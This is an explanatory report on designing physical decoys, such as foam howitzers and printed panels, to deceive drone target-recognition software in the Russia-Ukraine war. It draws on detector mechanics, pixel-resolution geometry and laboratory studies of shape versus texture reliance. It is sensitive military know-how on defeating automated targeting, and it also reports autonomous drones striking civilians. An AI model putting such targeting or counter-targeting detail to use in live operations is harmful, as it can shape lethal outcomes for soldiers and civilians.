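# Designing physical decoys to deceive machine-vision target recognition

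## How automated target recognition works and what a decoy must do to it

A military decoy is a physical imitation, such as an inflatable tank or a wooden howitzer, that an army sets out so that the enemy mistakes it for a real target. If it works, the enemy wastes a shell or a drone on it instead of hitting something valuable. Camouflage is paint or a covering that keeps the enemy from noticing or recognising a real object. Both are far older than computers, and for most of their history they only had to deceive people, such as pilots or analysts studying aerial photographs.

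In the Russia-Ukraine war, some of the cameras also feed software for automated target recognition, which means finding military objects in a sensor's output and sorting them by type. Since the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles have carried a simpler, related system that compares camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. The missile uses this comparison to work out its own position, not to identify objects such as trucks.

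Developers now use neural networks for this, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers show the network many labelled images, called training data, and adjust millions of internal numbers until its output matches the labels. A classifier is a network that assigns a class label, such as "truck" or "tank", to an image or part of one. A detector marks each object in an image with a box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

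### One frame, from camera to strike

A drone's small on-board computer can rarely run a neural network on every pixel of every frame, so the software first shrinks each frame by blending neighbouring pixels. If the camera's frames are 1,920 pixels wide and the software shrinks them to 640, a common size, each new pixel replaces a three-by-three block of the original, and finer detail is lost before the network runs. Some developers instead cut the frame into tiles and process each at full resolution, which keeps the detail but takes longer.

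How much a drone can do with the frame depends partly on its hardware. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN describe two grades of hardware. A credit-card-sized board such as a Raspberry Pi can keep a drone on course towards an object that an operator has chosen. Finding and classifying objects takes a more expensive module such as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, which is still an ordinary civilian product.

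The detector passes the shrunken frame through layers of filters. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to combinations of these, up to something like a whole vehicle. Laboratory tests are needed to determine how far networks rely on outline (the overall shape) and how far on texture (the small-scale pattern of a surface). The network outputs hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, each with scores. In many designs, the confidence score is the product of two estimates. If the network gives 0.9 for the box containing an object and 0.7 for that object being a truck, the truck score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

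A score of 0.63 doesn't guarantee that 63 of every 100 boxes with that score hold trucks, even though it looks like a probability. Training fits the scores to the training data, so neither a high nor a low score is reliable for an object that is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in those data. A crude mock-up may well be such an object.

The software then discards any detection whose confidence score is below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps the truck detection, which scored 0.63. With a threshold of 0.7, it discards the same detection. Newdick (2026) writes in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that if paint distorts a vehicle's appearance enough, the match may fall short of the level of corroboration that would lead to a strike.

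Recognition systems rarely report a target from a single frame. Tracking software compares the boxes in successive frames and joins those that overlap well into a single track. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical ones. A developer might require detections in six frames out of ten before the system reports a target. The system would then not report a decoy that the detector scores at 0.8 confidence from one angle but 0.2 from the next few.

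Many drones carry only a simpler tracker, usually described in reports from the war as lock-on. The operator selects an object, and the tracker stores its image and steers the drone towards whatever matches that image in later frames. The tracker doesn't need to classify the object, so it will follow a wooden howitzer as readily as a steel one. A decoy therefore mainly has to deceive the operator.

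A drone can also lose its target after locking on. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from late January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

The last step is the attack, and systems differ in how much of it they leave to people. With a human "in the loop", software may find and follow the object, but a person orders the strike. With a human "on the loop", the system selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. "Out of the loop" means that no person takes part. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the first arrangement that its reporter watched at a site outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a drone made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law towards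 an old car on a dirt road and selected the car, and a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. On this model, the computer controls the last 500 m of the flight.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement, makes an operator's confirmation of a target a weaker check. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN cite a June 2025 study that deals with this bias, by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The faster the software proposes targets, the less time the operator has to check each one. An operator who sees a box labelled "tank, 0.91" is already inclined to believe it, so a decoy that fools the detector is more likely to fool the operator too.

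### Two kinds of error and three aims

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a report of a target where there is none. A false negative is a real target that the detector fails to report. Two ratios sum up how often each happens:

- recall = real targets reported ÷ all real targets present
- precision = real targets reported ÷ everything reported as a target

In 2025, the Ukrainian defence ministry said that Avengers, its platform for searching drone video, could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams and needed 2.2 seconds to detect an object, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do*. If the 70% is a share of all the equipment in view, the software has a recall of about 0.7 and misses about 30% of it. The figure does not measure precision, which decoys lower.

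In a hypothetical example, 20 real trucks stand in an area, and a detector with a recall of 0.7 reports 14 of them and nothing else, so its precision is 1. The defenders add 20 decoys, and the detector reports 7 of those as trucks. Precision falls to 14 ÷ 21, or about 0.67, so one strike in three would hit a decoy. The attackers can raise the detection threshold to exclude decoys, but this also excludes real trucks that score low because they are seen at a bad angle. If the higher threshold leaves 2 decoys and 8 real trucks, precision rises to 0.8 but recall drops to 0.4. The detector now misses six real trucks that it used to report, so the decoys have protected those trucks without drawing fire.

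A decoy is meant to cause a false positive, and camouflage a false negative. A third aim is to make the detector misclassify an object, such as by reporting a tank as a truck or an army truck as a civilian van. The detector still reports the object, but under a label that may not interest the attacker.

Making a convincing decoy is harder than camouflaging a vehicle. Camouflage succeeds if the score drops below the threshold, and many different appearances can achieve this because the vehicle doesn't have to resemble anything in particular. A decoy has to supply enough positive evidence for one particular class, such as a truck, and keep supplying it from frame to frame as the drone approaches and the angle changes.

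The decoy must also imitate a class that the network has learned. The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that its network, trained on hours of combat footage, recognises vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. That network might register a dummy radar mast as a poor match for "vehicle" or not detect it at all. It helps if the decoy imitates something the enemy wants to hit. In *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov says that intelligence staff give the drone units priorities before a hunt, down to the type of vehicle and its cargo.

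### Pixels on target

How closely a decoy must resemble a real vehicle depends on how many pixels of it reach the network. A camera covers a width of 2 × d × tan(θ/2), where d is the distance and θ is the angle of view. At 1,000 m, a 30-degree view covers about 536 m. An image 1,920 pixels wide then has about 3.6 pixels per metre, so a 7 m vehicle seen from the side spans about 25 pixels. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels wide reduces that to about 8.

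| Distance | Width of view | 7 m vehicle, full frame | 7 m vehicle, frame resized to 640 | Ground per pixel, full / resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 536 m | 25 pixels | 8 pixels | 28 cm / 84 cm |
| 500 m | 268 m | 50 pixels | 17 pixels | 14 cm / 42 cm |
| 300 m | 161 m | 84 pixels | 28 pixels | 8 cm / 25 cm |

At 8 pixels, the image shows only the vehicle's rough proportions, its brightness against the ground and perhaps its shadow. A wheel 1.2 m across covers little more than one pixel, and a gun barrel is indistinguishable from the background. Seen end-on, a truck 2.5 m wide is 3 pixels across. A plain box of the right size and colour could produce almost the same pixels as a real truck, but the detector may score both below the threshold because even the real truck shows so little detail.

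The outline becomes useful between 25 and 28 pixels. The cab is now distinct from the cargo bed, a turret is distinct from a hull, and wheels appear as dark spots 4 or 5 pixels wide. A barrel 15 cm thick is still narrower than a pixel and appears, if at all, as a faint line. Paint stripes 20 cm wide mostly average out to an intermediate shade.

When the target spans 84 pixels, each covering about 8 cm of ground, surface details become visible. The barrel is nearly 2 pixels thick, the stripes are distinct, and a wheel's rim can be told apart from its tyre. On a decoy, sagging fabric also becomes visible, as does a flat panel where there should be a recess. A decoy that passes at 1,000 m can therefore fail at 300 m, and a drone that searches from a distance and then flies in captures both views within about a minute.

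These are best-case figures that ignore haze, vibration and video compression. First-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers through a live video feed, usually have much wider lenses, so a target covers fewer pixels. With a 90-degree view and the same 1,920 pixels, a 7 m vehicle at 500 m spans about 13 pixels, and 4 or 5 after resizing. This is consistent with a Ukrainian drone maker's statement in May 2025, reported by the Institute for the Study of War, that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m.

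### How much of this is automatic in late 2026

The Institute for the Study of War was sceptical on 2 June 2025, judging that neither army had used AI drones at scale. Drones with machine vision could stay locked on a target through jamming, but they could not tell targets apart by themselves and relied on a person to identify them. The same Ukrainian maker called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble with moving targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the institute cites, also describes partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical in decisions to engage.

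Even then there were exceptions. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert, cited by the institute, described a Russian drone with a Jetson module that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets and could strike without human authorisation. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six.

In February 2026 the general judgement had barely changed. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri based on interviews in Ukraine, found that most frontline software did narrow jobs such as final guidance, route correction and tracking, and that people kept control of lethal decisions.

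Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) quotes the defence ministry as saying in June that drones in Ukraine's "middle strike" campaign against Russian supply routes increasingly relied on AI. The Azov officer whom Altman interviewed that month said the corps had begun using modified fixed-wing drones in combat in January or February 2026. These drones, which include the American-made Hornet, reached up to 250 km. Their software guides the final approach, and in autonomous mode it can also recognise the type of target and engage it without an operator. The officer said that, under corps policy, a person decides whether to strike.

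That statement describes a rule and comes from a member of the unit that made it. The officer also wavered between "usually" and "exclusively", and the difference matters greatly for a decoy. When the rule is followed, the decoy must first attract the detector and then convince an operator who has a video feed and can judge whether a fuel truck belongs on that stretch of road. It only has to fool the detector if the link fails or the crew takes the operator out of the decision.

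The largest number comes from Rozouvan (2026), *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, a report for the defence publisher Janes. On 2 September a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. If that is right, the institute's "not at scale" assessment from fifteen months earlier is out of date, at least for this class of drone. But the claim rests on one unnamed source, and "guidance and targeting" could mean anything from locking onto a target an operator chose to searching for targets by software alone.

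A report published two days later seems to contradict the Janes report. Скубей (2026), in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, for the Russian state outlet RT, reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, had said that Russia was ahead in drones with neural networks and that Ukraine did not yet use the technology on a mass scale. Beskrestnov reportedly named the Russian V2U and a new version of the Molniya, and said that Russian software could recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon. RT has an obvious interest in the story, but both reports can be true if Beskrestnov meant drones that choose their own targets and the Janes source included drones that finish an attack a person began. Later that month, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, still said that the technology could not fully replace the operator.

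Most reports of software choosing targets with nobody in control come from Russian strikes on cities. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion article in The Moscow Times, writes that on 6 July a drone with no connection to its operator selected targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, and nine people died. Beskrestnov said in NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) that Ukrainian jamming had cut off the drones' satellite navigation and radio control, so they relied on on-board guidance and struck more or less anywhere. Скуратов (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Russia increasingly uses automatic target detection over Kyiv to get around jamming.

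Beskrestnov infers this from where the drones fell, but drones that had lost their way would also produce scattered hits. The claim that the capability exists has broader support. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that existing hardware and software can search an area, classify what is there and attack it without an operator. They add that even a 25% error rate would not deter the attackers, since the weapons are cheap and numerous. An attacker who accepts such errors will hit many decoys and may not much mind, which limits the value of each decoy.

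In early December, Kryzhanivska (2026) likewise wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian drones and missiles can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Russia had recently been sending its jet drones by day, although they do better at night. Kryzhanivska cites analysts who suspect Russia is doing this to train and calibrate the autonomous systems for later attacks.

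## Laboratory tests of whether networks recognise outline or texture

A frame of the right size under a plain sheet costs far less than a replica with real wheels, a glazed cab and convincing paint, and it will be enough to deceive trained detectors if they rely on coarse outline. Laboratory tests only partly support the idea that they do, and the best-known early results contradict it. Nearly all of these tests used classifiers rather than detectors, and everyday photographs of cats, chairs and cars rather than drone video, so applying the results to a supply road in Ukraine takes some guesswork.

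### A cat with an elephant's skin

Many researchers used to assume that networks recognise objects by shape, because a network's later layers combine edges into larger features. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using "cue conflict" pictures in which an object's shape and texture match different labels.

One of these pictures began as a photograph of a tabby cat. The researchers used a style-transfer program, which redraws one image with the surface look of another, to give the cat an elephant's grey, wrinkled skin. The cat's contours stayed in place, and people still see a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a score of 71.1%. It labelled the altered one "Indian elephant" with a score of 63.9%, and nearly all of the remainder went to a lemur and a black swan.

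The full set had 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories, including trucks, cars, aeroplanes and boats. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then picked a category. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

All four networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A network can label many of these photographs correctly without learning outlines. A modified ResNet-50 that could only pool evidence from patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of them. Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every picture in the collection with that of a randomly chosen painting, so that textures such as fur or chrome no longer indicated the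 category. The patch-limited design scored only 10% on these pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them followed shape in 81% of its choices, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs.

The network's design was the same both times, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data. A decoy designer rarely knows which pictures the enemy used for training, so an outline that fools one army's detector may not fool another's.

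In a further small test, the researchers used their networks as the front end of a detector for everyday objects and scored it out of 100 on a standard measure that combines precision and recall. The detector scored 70.7 with the ordinary network and 75.1 with a network trained on both restyled and ordinary pictures, then tuned on the ordinary ones. The researchers took this as a sign that shape helps a detector draw its boxes. But the detector scored only 70.6 with a network trained solely on restyled pictures, which should favour shape most, so the gain may come more from variety in the training data.

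In this research, "shape" includes contours inside the object, such as the edge between a cab and its windscreen, as well as what a decoy designer would call the outline. So a network that scores high on shape can still need more than a silhouette to recognise an object.

### Silhouettes and scrambled parts

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) came closer to the decoy problem by removing surface detail altogether and showing two ImageNet-trained networks 40 black silhouettes on white. The better network, VGG-19, had the right label among its top five guesses for 20 of them. It did better on man-made objects (13 of 20) than on animals (7 of 20), perhaps because man-made objects are rigid and have distinctive parts. This difference is mildly encouraging for decoys that imitate man-made objects such as trucks.

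VGG-19 did much worse on the same silhouettes in other colours, recognising 7 of the 40 in white on black and 9 in red on white. It recognised a black cannon but not a red one, for which its labels included "fire engine". It recognised only 2 of 40 line drawings, which show only the contour. An outline evidently helped the network only when the area inside it also looked plausible.

In another test, Baker and colleagues filled silhouettes with the surface of a different object. The label matching the shape outscored the label matching the texture for 14 of 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals. The absolute scores were mostly poor, and an aeroplane with an otter's fur, for example, was labelled a hatchet, a nail or a hook.

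The last experiment bears most directly on coarse outline. The researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a warplane, a hammer and a violin, and rearranged their parts into incoherent wholes. The network's top five labels still included the right one for five of the six. Ten students, given one second per picture, named only 23% of them. The researchers then kept each overall outline but gave it a saw-toothed edge. Students named 92% of these pictures, while the network named none.

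VGG-19 responded to short stretches of edge and largely ignored how they fitted together. The saw-toothed warplane had the coarse outline that is sufficient according to the decoy claim, but VGG-19 did not recognise it. However, the test used only six pictures, and VGG-19 dates from 2014.

### The case against texture bias

Later networks follow shape more often. Many of them are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare every patch with every other, whereas older convolutional networks start with small areas of the image and combine them into larger ones. On the cue-conflict pictures, a transformer with 22 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) follows shape in 87% of its choices, according to figures collected in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). A model this large is far too big for a drone's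 on-board computer.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) questioned the original test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They pointed out that style transfer had spread the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat, so the picture contained more texture than shape. Some "textures" also had contours of their own. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

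They also objected that a conflict shows only which cue determines a network's answer when two disagree, not how much worse it performs when one is missing. A decoy can present either situation. A truck-shaped frame under a brown tarpaulin creates a conflict if tarpaulins in the training data mostly cover haystacks, while the same frame in plain matt paint just lacks texture.

Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs in 16 categories and weakened one kind of information at a time. Cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares destroys the overall arrangement but leaves large parts whole. A 6 × 6 grid breaks up the parts too, since each square is only about 37 pixels wide. A smoothing filter that spares strong edges removes much of the texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. The table shows the share of original accuracy kept by each network and by a group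 of 20 people.

| | Overall arrangement shuffled | Parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT (a transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

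Removing texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance about as much as disrupting the overall arrangement did, and breaking up the parts reduced it far more. On this evidence, the network relied mainly on local shape (the form of individual parts), which is consistent with Baker and colleagues' result for the scrambled warplane. Better training more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained when the parts were broken up. MobileNetV3, a compact network designed for phones and similar devices, performed worst of all, and it is the closest in the table to what a cheap drone could carry.

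The method has a weakness of its own. A 6 × 6 shuffle may simply do more damage than a smoothing filter, in which case the 28% reflects the severity of the treatment and not what the network depends on. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* and tried to put the treatments on one scale. They described every picture with a fixed set of simple measurements that involve no neural network. They then computed a ratio, J, of how far apart the categories lie to how spread out each category is. Their index of damage is:

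damage = 1 − (J after treatment ÷ J before treatment)

Any treatment that halves J has a damage of 0.5. The researchers compared blur, which removes texture, with rubber-sheet warping, which distorts shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blur, which shifted the conclusion back towards reliance on texture.

That reversal is less complete than it looks. Blur softens contours as well as surfaces. By one of Jiang and colleagues' measures, edges kept only 57% of their original agreement with the clean picture at a typical setting. Warping bends a wheel but leaves it recognisable, whereas a 6 × 6 shuffle may cut it into quarters. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that needs crisp, intact parts.

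The quality of the cue-conflict pictures is also in dispute. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed the pictures to people, who agreed poorly on what the textures were. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for textures in a cleaner set that the team made. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49, almost an even split, on the new ones. But the even split depends partly on the team's choice of categories for the new set, which has ten that people know by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they know by texture, such as strawberries.

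Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), including Geirhos, defended the old pictures in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* Only 6 of the 1,200 pictures were too hard for every one of the 19 models they tested, all of which work with both images and text. This standard is lenient, since a picture passes if just one model succeeds on it.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test of whether networks recognise overall arrangement. It uses sets of 16 square tiles that form one picture, such as a wolf, in one order and a different picture, such as an elephant, in another. Because both pictures contain the same tiles, a network can't tell them apart by local detail alone. It scores only if it names both correctly, which guessing would achieve less than 2% of the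 time.

The results for 86 networks ranged from near zero to near-human. Two transformers of the same size, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), scored 24% and 78%. The lower-scoring one had learned from labels alone, and the other from images paired with text. Training on restyled pictures, which had sharply raised the shape share in 2018, barely changed this score. So some recent networks are sensitive to how an object's parts fit together, contrary to what Baker and colleagues found in older ones, but you can't identify them from ordinary accuracy figures.

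### What blur, distance and heat leave behind

All these photographs were sharp, and the object usually filled much of the frame, which is seldom true of images from a drone. As distance increases, stripes and patches of rust average out to a single shade, while the outline spans many pixels and stays visible from much farther away. Haze, vibration and video compression also destroy fine detail first.

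Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had turned into a classifier, followed shape in 99% of its choices. Wolff and colleagues noticed that it shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which offered an alternative to the usual explanation that learning to generate pictures teaches a network about shape. When they shrank the input of an ordinary transformer to the same size, without retraining it, the share of its choices that followed shape rose from 60% to 91%. A moderate blur raised it to 96%, the same as for people. The effect held for almost all the networks they tried, including older convolutional ones.

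This is the best support for the coarse-outline claim. The network was the same throughout, but the picture no longer contained enough texture for it to rely on. An object that fills most of a 64-pixel picture is perhaps 50 pixels long. Under the first section's assumptions, a 7 m vehicle is roughly that long in a full-width frame at 500 m. After the software has shrunk the frame, the vehicle appears that small at less than 200 m.

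The shape share leaves out every picture for which the network named neither the shape nor the texture, so it can rise even as the network becomes less accurate. Across 17 sets of mostly distorted pictures, the transformer's accuracy fell only slightly, from 78% to 75% after shrinking and to 72% after blurring. Blur affects convolutional networks more. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, five of them kept an average of 68% of their original accuracy after a typical blur, while five transformers kept 84%. Blur therefore makes outline more important but recognition less reliable, for both real vehicles and decoys.

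How well a network copes with blur also depends on its training. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on restyled pictures was worse than the ordinary one at recognising blurred images, though it did better under almost every other distortion, possibly because the paintings used for restyling are full of fine brushwork. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, started training with blurred images and gradually sharpened them, as an infant's eyesight sharpens. This produced networks that favour shape. A military developer who expects distant targets has good reason to include small and blurred examples in the training data, and a detector trained that way should be more easily fooled by a decoy with the right proportions.

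Thermal cameras remove texture differently, by recording the heat that surfaces give off. Two colours of paint at the same temperature look nearly alike, so a camouflage pattern can vanish. A vehicle still appears as a bright or dark shape, with hot spots at the engine and exhaust. Small thermal cameras also tend to have fewer pixels than daylight ones, which blurs the shape. But the outline appears only where the object is warmer or colder than the ground behind it, so a sheet of fabric at the same temperature as the field may show no outline.

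The ground still has thermal texture from stones, bushes and patches of damp soil. *LSP-ST* (2025), a study of how to find small targets in infrared images, compared a network adapted to favour shape with a general-purpose one. In heavily textured scenes the general-purpose network reported many targets that weren't there, which *LSP-ST* attributes to its reliance on texture. The evidence for this is a set of example images, so it is suggestive at best. If the explanation is right, developers of thermal detectors will make them rely more on shape to reduce false alarms from bushes, which will also make them easier to fool with a warm object of the right shape.

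### Parts inside a fixed outline

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, tested how classifiers respond when a ship's outline stays the same but the details inside it change. In photographs of 26 types of vessel, they replaced parts of one ship with the same parts of another, trimming each replacement to fit the original outline exactly. Cutting and pasting can confuse a classifier by itself, so they also swapped parts between ships of the same type and subtracted that effect, which accounted for about two-thirds of the raw change.

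Replacing the superstructure (the cranes, bridge and stacked containers above the deck) lowered the classifier's score for the correct type by 0.25. When a ship had the superstructure of one type and the hull of another, the classifier labelled it by its superstructure in 73% of cases, by its hull in 4.8%, and as a third type in the rest. For 44% of the ships, one well-chosen swap, covering about a third of the length of either the hull or the superstructure, changed the label. All of these ships had a correct outline.

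Mohammad and Younis repeated the test on cars, using a classifier that distinguishes 196 models. The roof and windows carried about half of the total influence, the front of the car 4%, and the wheels almost none. Every car has wheels, so they don't help to tell one model from another, but a detector that has to tell a truck from a shed may depend on them heavily. A decoy may therefore still need wheels, because the parts that matter are those that distinguish the right label from the most likely wrong ones.

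By that reasoning, a gun barrel should matter a great deal, because it distinguishes a howitzer from a farm trailer. Baker and colleagues thought their network had correctly recognised some objects by similar features, such as the long, thin tubes of a trombone and the claw of a hammer. However, none of these studies tested barrels or turrets, and the camera can't resolve a barrel at long range.

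### Long range, short range and the view from above

At long range, it is roughly true that a coarse outline is enough, and extra work on the surface is wasted. Contrast seems to matter as much as proportions, since changing the colour of the black silhouettes affected how well networks recognised them. But the real vehicle may also score below the threshold at this distance, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a plain shape would score higher than the vehicle it copies.

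The claim fails at short range, where the network can use texture and, above all, parts. With a small or older network, a designer would expect edges and fittings to matter more than an accurate overall form. A crisp wheel arch slightly out of place may do less harm than a sagging edge in the right place. A person watching the same video relies more on overall form, as the students did when they recognised the saw-toothed warplane but not the scrambled one. Newer networks come closer to the human pattern, so a designer who doesn't know which kind the enemy uses has to get both the parts and their arrangement right.

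Overhead imagery is the least studied case and probably the hardest to judge. Burgert and colleagues ran their suppression test on five collections of high-resolution overhead images. Removing texture impaired networks trained on these images more than networks trained on everyday photographs or medical scans. Colour also mattered, and breaking up shapes mattered less than it did for everyday photographs. But the labels in those collections mostly describe kinds of land, such as fields and residential areas, which hardly have an outline, so the result may not hold for vehicles.

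Where experiments are lacking, geometry offers some guidance. From directly overhead, a truck is close to a plain rectangle with its wheels hidden, and its outline does little to distinguish it from a shipping container or a shed. A network therefore has to rely more on the surface of the roof and cargo bed. Outline should be more useful for recognising a tank, because its turret and barrel are still visible, or an aircraft, because its wings and tail are. The surroundings may also help. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the object from a photograph and networks still guessed what it was better than chance from the background. A rectangle on a road, with tracks leading up to it, may therefore pass for a truck more easily than the same rectangle in an untouched field.

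## Ukrainian, British and Russian mock-ups and the reports of testing them against software

None of those experiments involved a military decoy. The BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that Ukraine and Russia have deployed many thousands of full-scale ones. The makers who have talked about their work mostly describe deceiving people, such as a pilot watching a video feed or an analyst looking at a satellite picture. Software detectors came into use later, and the decoys in the images they process are largely the same kinds that already worked on people.

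### Howitzers copied from photographs

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's military asked Metinvest, the country's largest steelmaker, to make decoys. The Wall Street Journal (2023) reported from the workshop, in an article Metinvest republished in adapted form, that staff printed pictures of weapons from the internet and copied them in light materials. They carved blocks of rigid foam using plywood stencils, and added plumbing parts and scrap. They made a mortar by mounting a length of sewage pipe on a disused satellite dish. A decoy D-20 howitzer took four days to build, an American M777 howitzer two weeks and a large 35D6 radar a month.

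These copies reproduce the outline and main parts in three dimensions, so from most directions a detector's image would show a barrel, wheels and a carriage in about the right proportions. The laboratory results suggest this is a good start at short range. Texture is probably the weaker cue, since painted foam lacks the wear and bare metal of a gun in use. The source pictures may also matter, because photographs of howitzers tend to be taken from ground level, and a modeller who relies on them has to guess at parts of the view from above, which is what a drone's camera records.

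The BBC describes plywood M777 decoys from the volunteer group Reaktyvna Poshta that come in flat packs and cost $500 to $600. Russia often attacks them with Lancet drones, which cost about $35,000 each. The group says one decoy, nicknamed Tolya, has survived at least 14 Lancets because troops keep mending it with tape and screws. Each repair presumably changes the decoy's appearance slightly, and so the image a detector receives.

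Makers differ most in how many parts they copy. One cheap replica of a BMP-1, a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle, is made of thick canvas over a wooden frame and reproduces little more than the outline. The War Zone's *Ukraine's air defense decoys keep getting better* describes a much more detailed decoy, a life-size copy of a launcher for the German IRIS-T SLM air-defence system that includes its eight-wheeled truck, stabilising legs and an access ladder. At 300 m, the camera assumed in the first section would show the legs but barely pick up the ladder's rungs.

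Much of this detail may be unnecessary at longer range. Modern War Institute's *False targets, real survivability* calls many Ukrainian decoys "medium fidelity", meaning that they look the same as real equipment in low-resolution video from reconnaissance drones at altitude.

Metinvest's workshop head told The Wall Street Journal that the Russians had hit about half of the 250 decoys delivered by then. This is the maker's own count, and interpreting it would require knowing how often the Russians hit real howitzers in similar positions and how many hits came from shells meant for something else. The count also doesn't show whether people or software picked the targets, though an operator usually chooses a Lancet's target.

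The makers could still learn from the hits. "At the beginning of the war it was very simple," a member of the team said in an article that Metinvest (2023) republished from The Guardian, because the Russians would fire at whatever they saw. The team has since made its models more realistic, which is a kind of tuning against whoever selects targets for the Russians. If software now does part of the selecting, the workshop could be tuning its decoys against a detector without knowing it, and it couldn't tell from strike counts alone.

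Wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets around a decoy also help make the position convincing. One Ukrainian brigade's decoys fooled a visiting commander into asking who had ordered the artillery there. Russian dummy tanks often have no track marks on the ground around them, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine's deceptive tactic*, although Russian troops sometimes make false ones. Track marks may also help deceive a detector, but they probably matter more to an operator, who can reason that a 60-tonne tank must have driven in from somewhere.

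### Printed panels and flat decoys

Britain's decoys rely more on texture. Taskforce Kindred, a Ministry of Defence team, arranges for digital images of real equipment to be printed on sheets of material and shipped to Kyiv, where people assemble the decoys within hours. Euromaidan Press' *The Times: UK sends Ukraine “Ikea-style” flat-packed decoys* (2025) reports this and lists the Challenger 2 tank, the AS-90 howitzer and the Raven air-defence system among the models. Ukrainska Pravda's *UK sends "Ikea-style" mock-ups of weapons to Ukraine to fool Russians* (2025) gives the same account, but both summarise the same article in The Times, so they don't corroborate each other.

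The stated reason for printing was that Russian drones and satellites could now tell inflatables from real equipment. The printed versions reportedly look real from as close as 25 m, and up to 30 accompany each real vehicle. Colonel Olly Todd, the team's procurement lead, said that "you could be quite easily fooled", but this is a person's judgement, and neither account mentions detection software.

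A 25 m standard is also far stricter than necessary to fool most detectors. At that distance, the first section's camera records about 7 mm per pixel, or 2 cm after the software shrinks the frame. At 300 m, most of the printed detail disappears, leaving patches of roughly the right colour. At closer range, the photographic dirt, hatches and wheels are visible, and they should work better than plain foam against a network that relies on texture.

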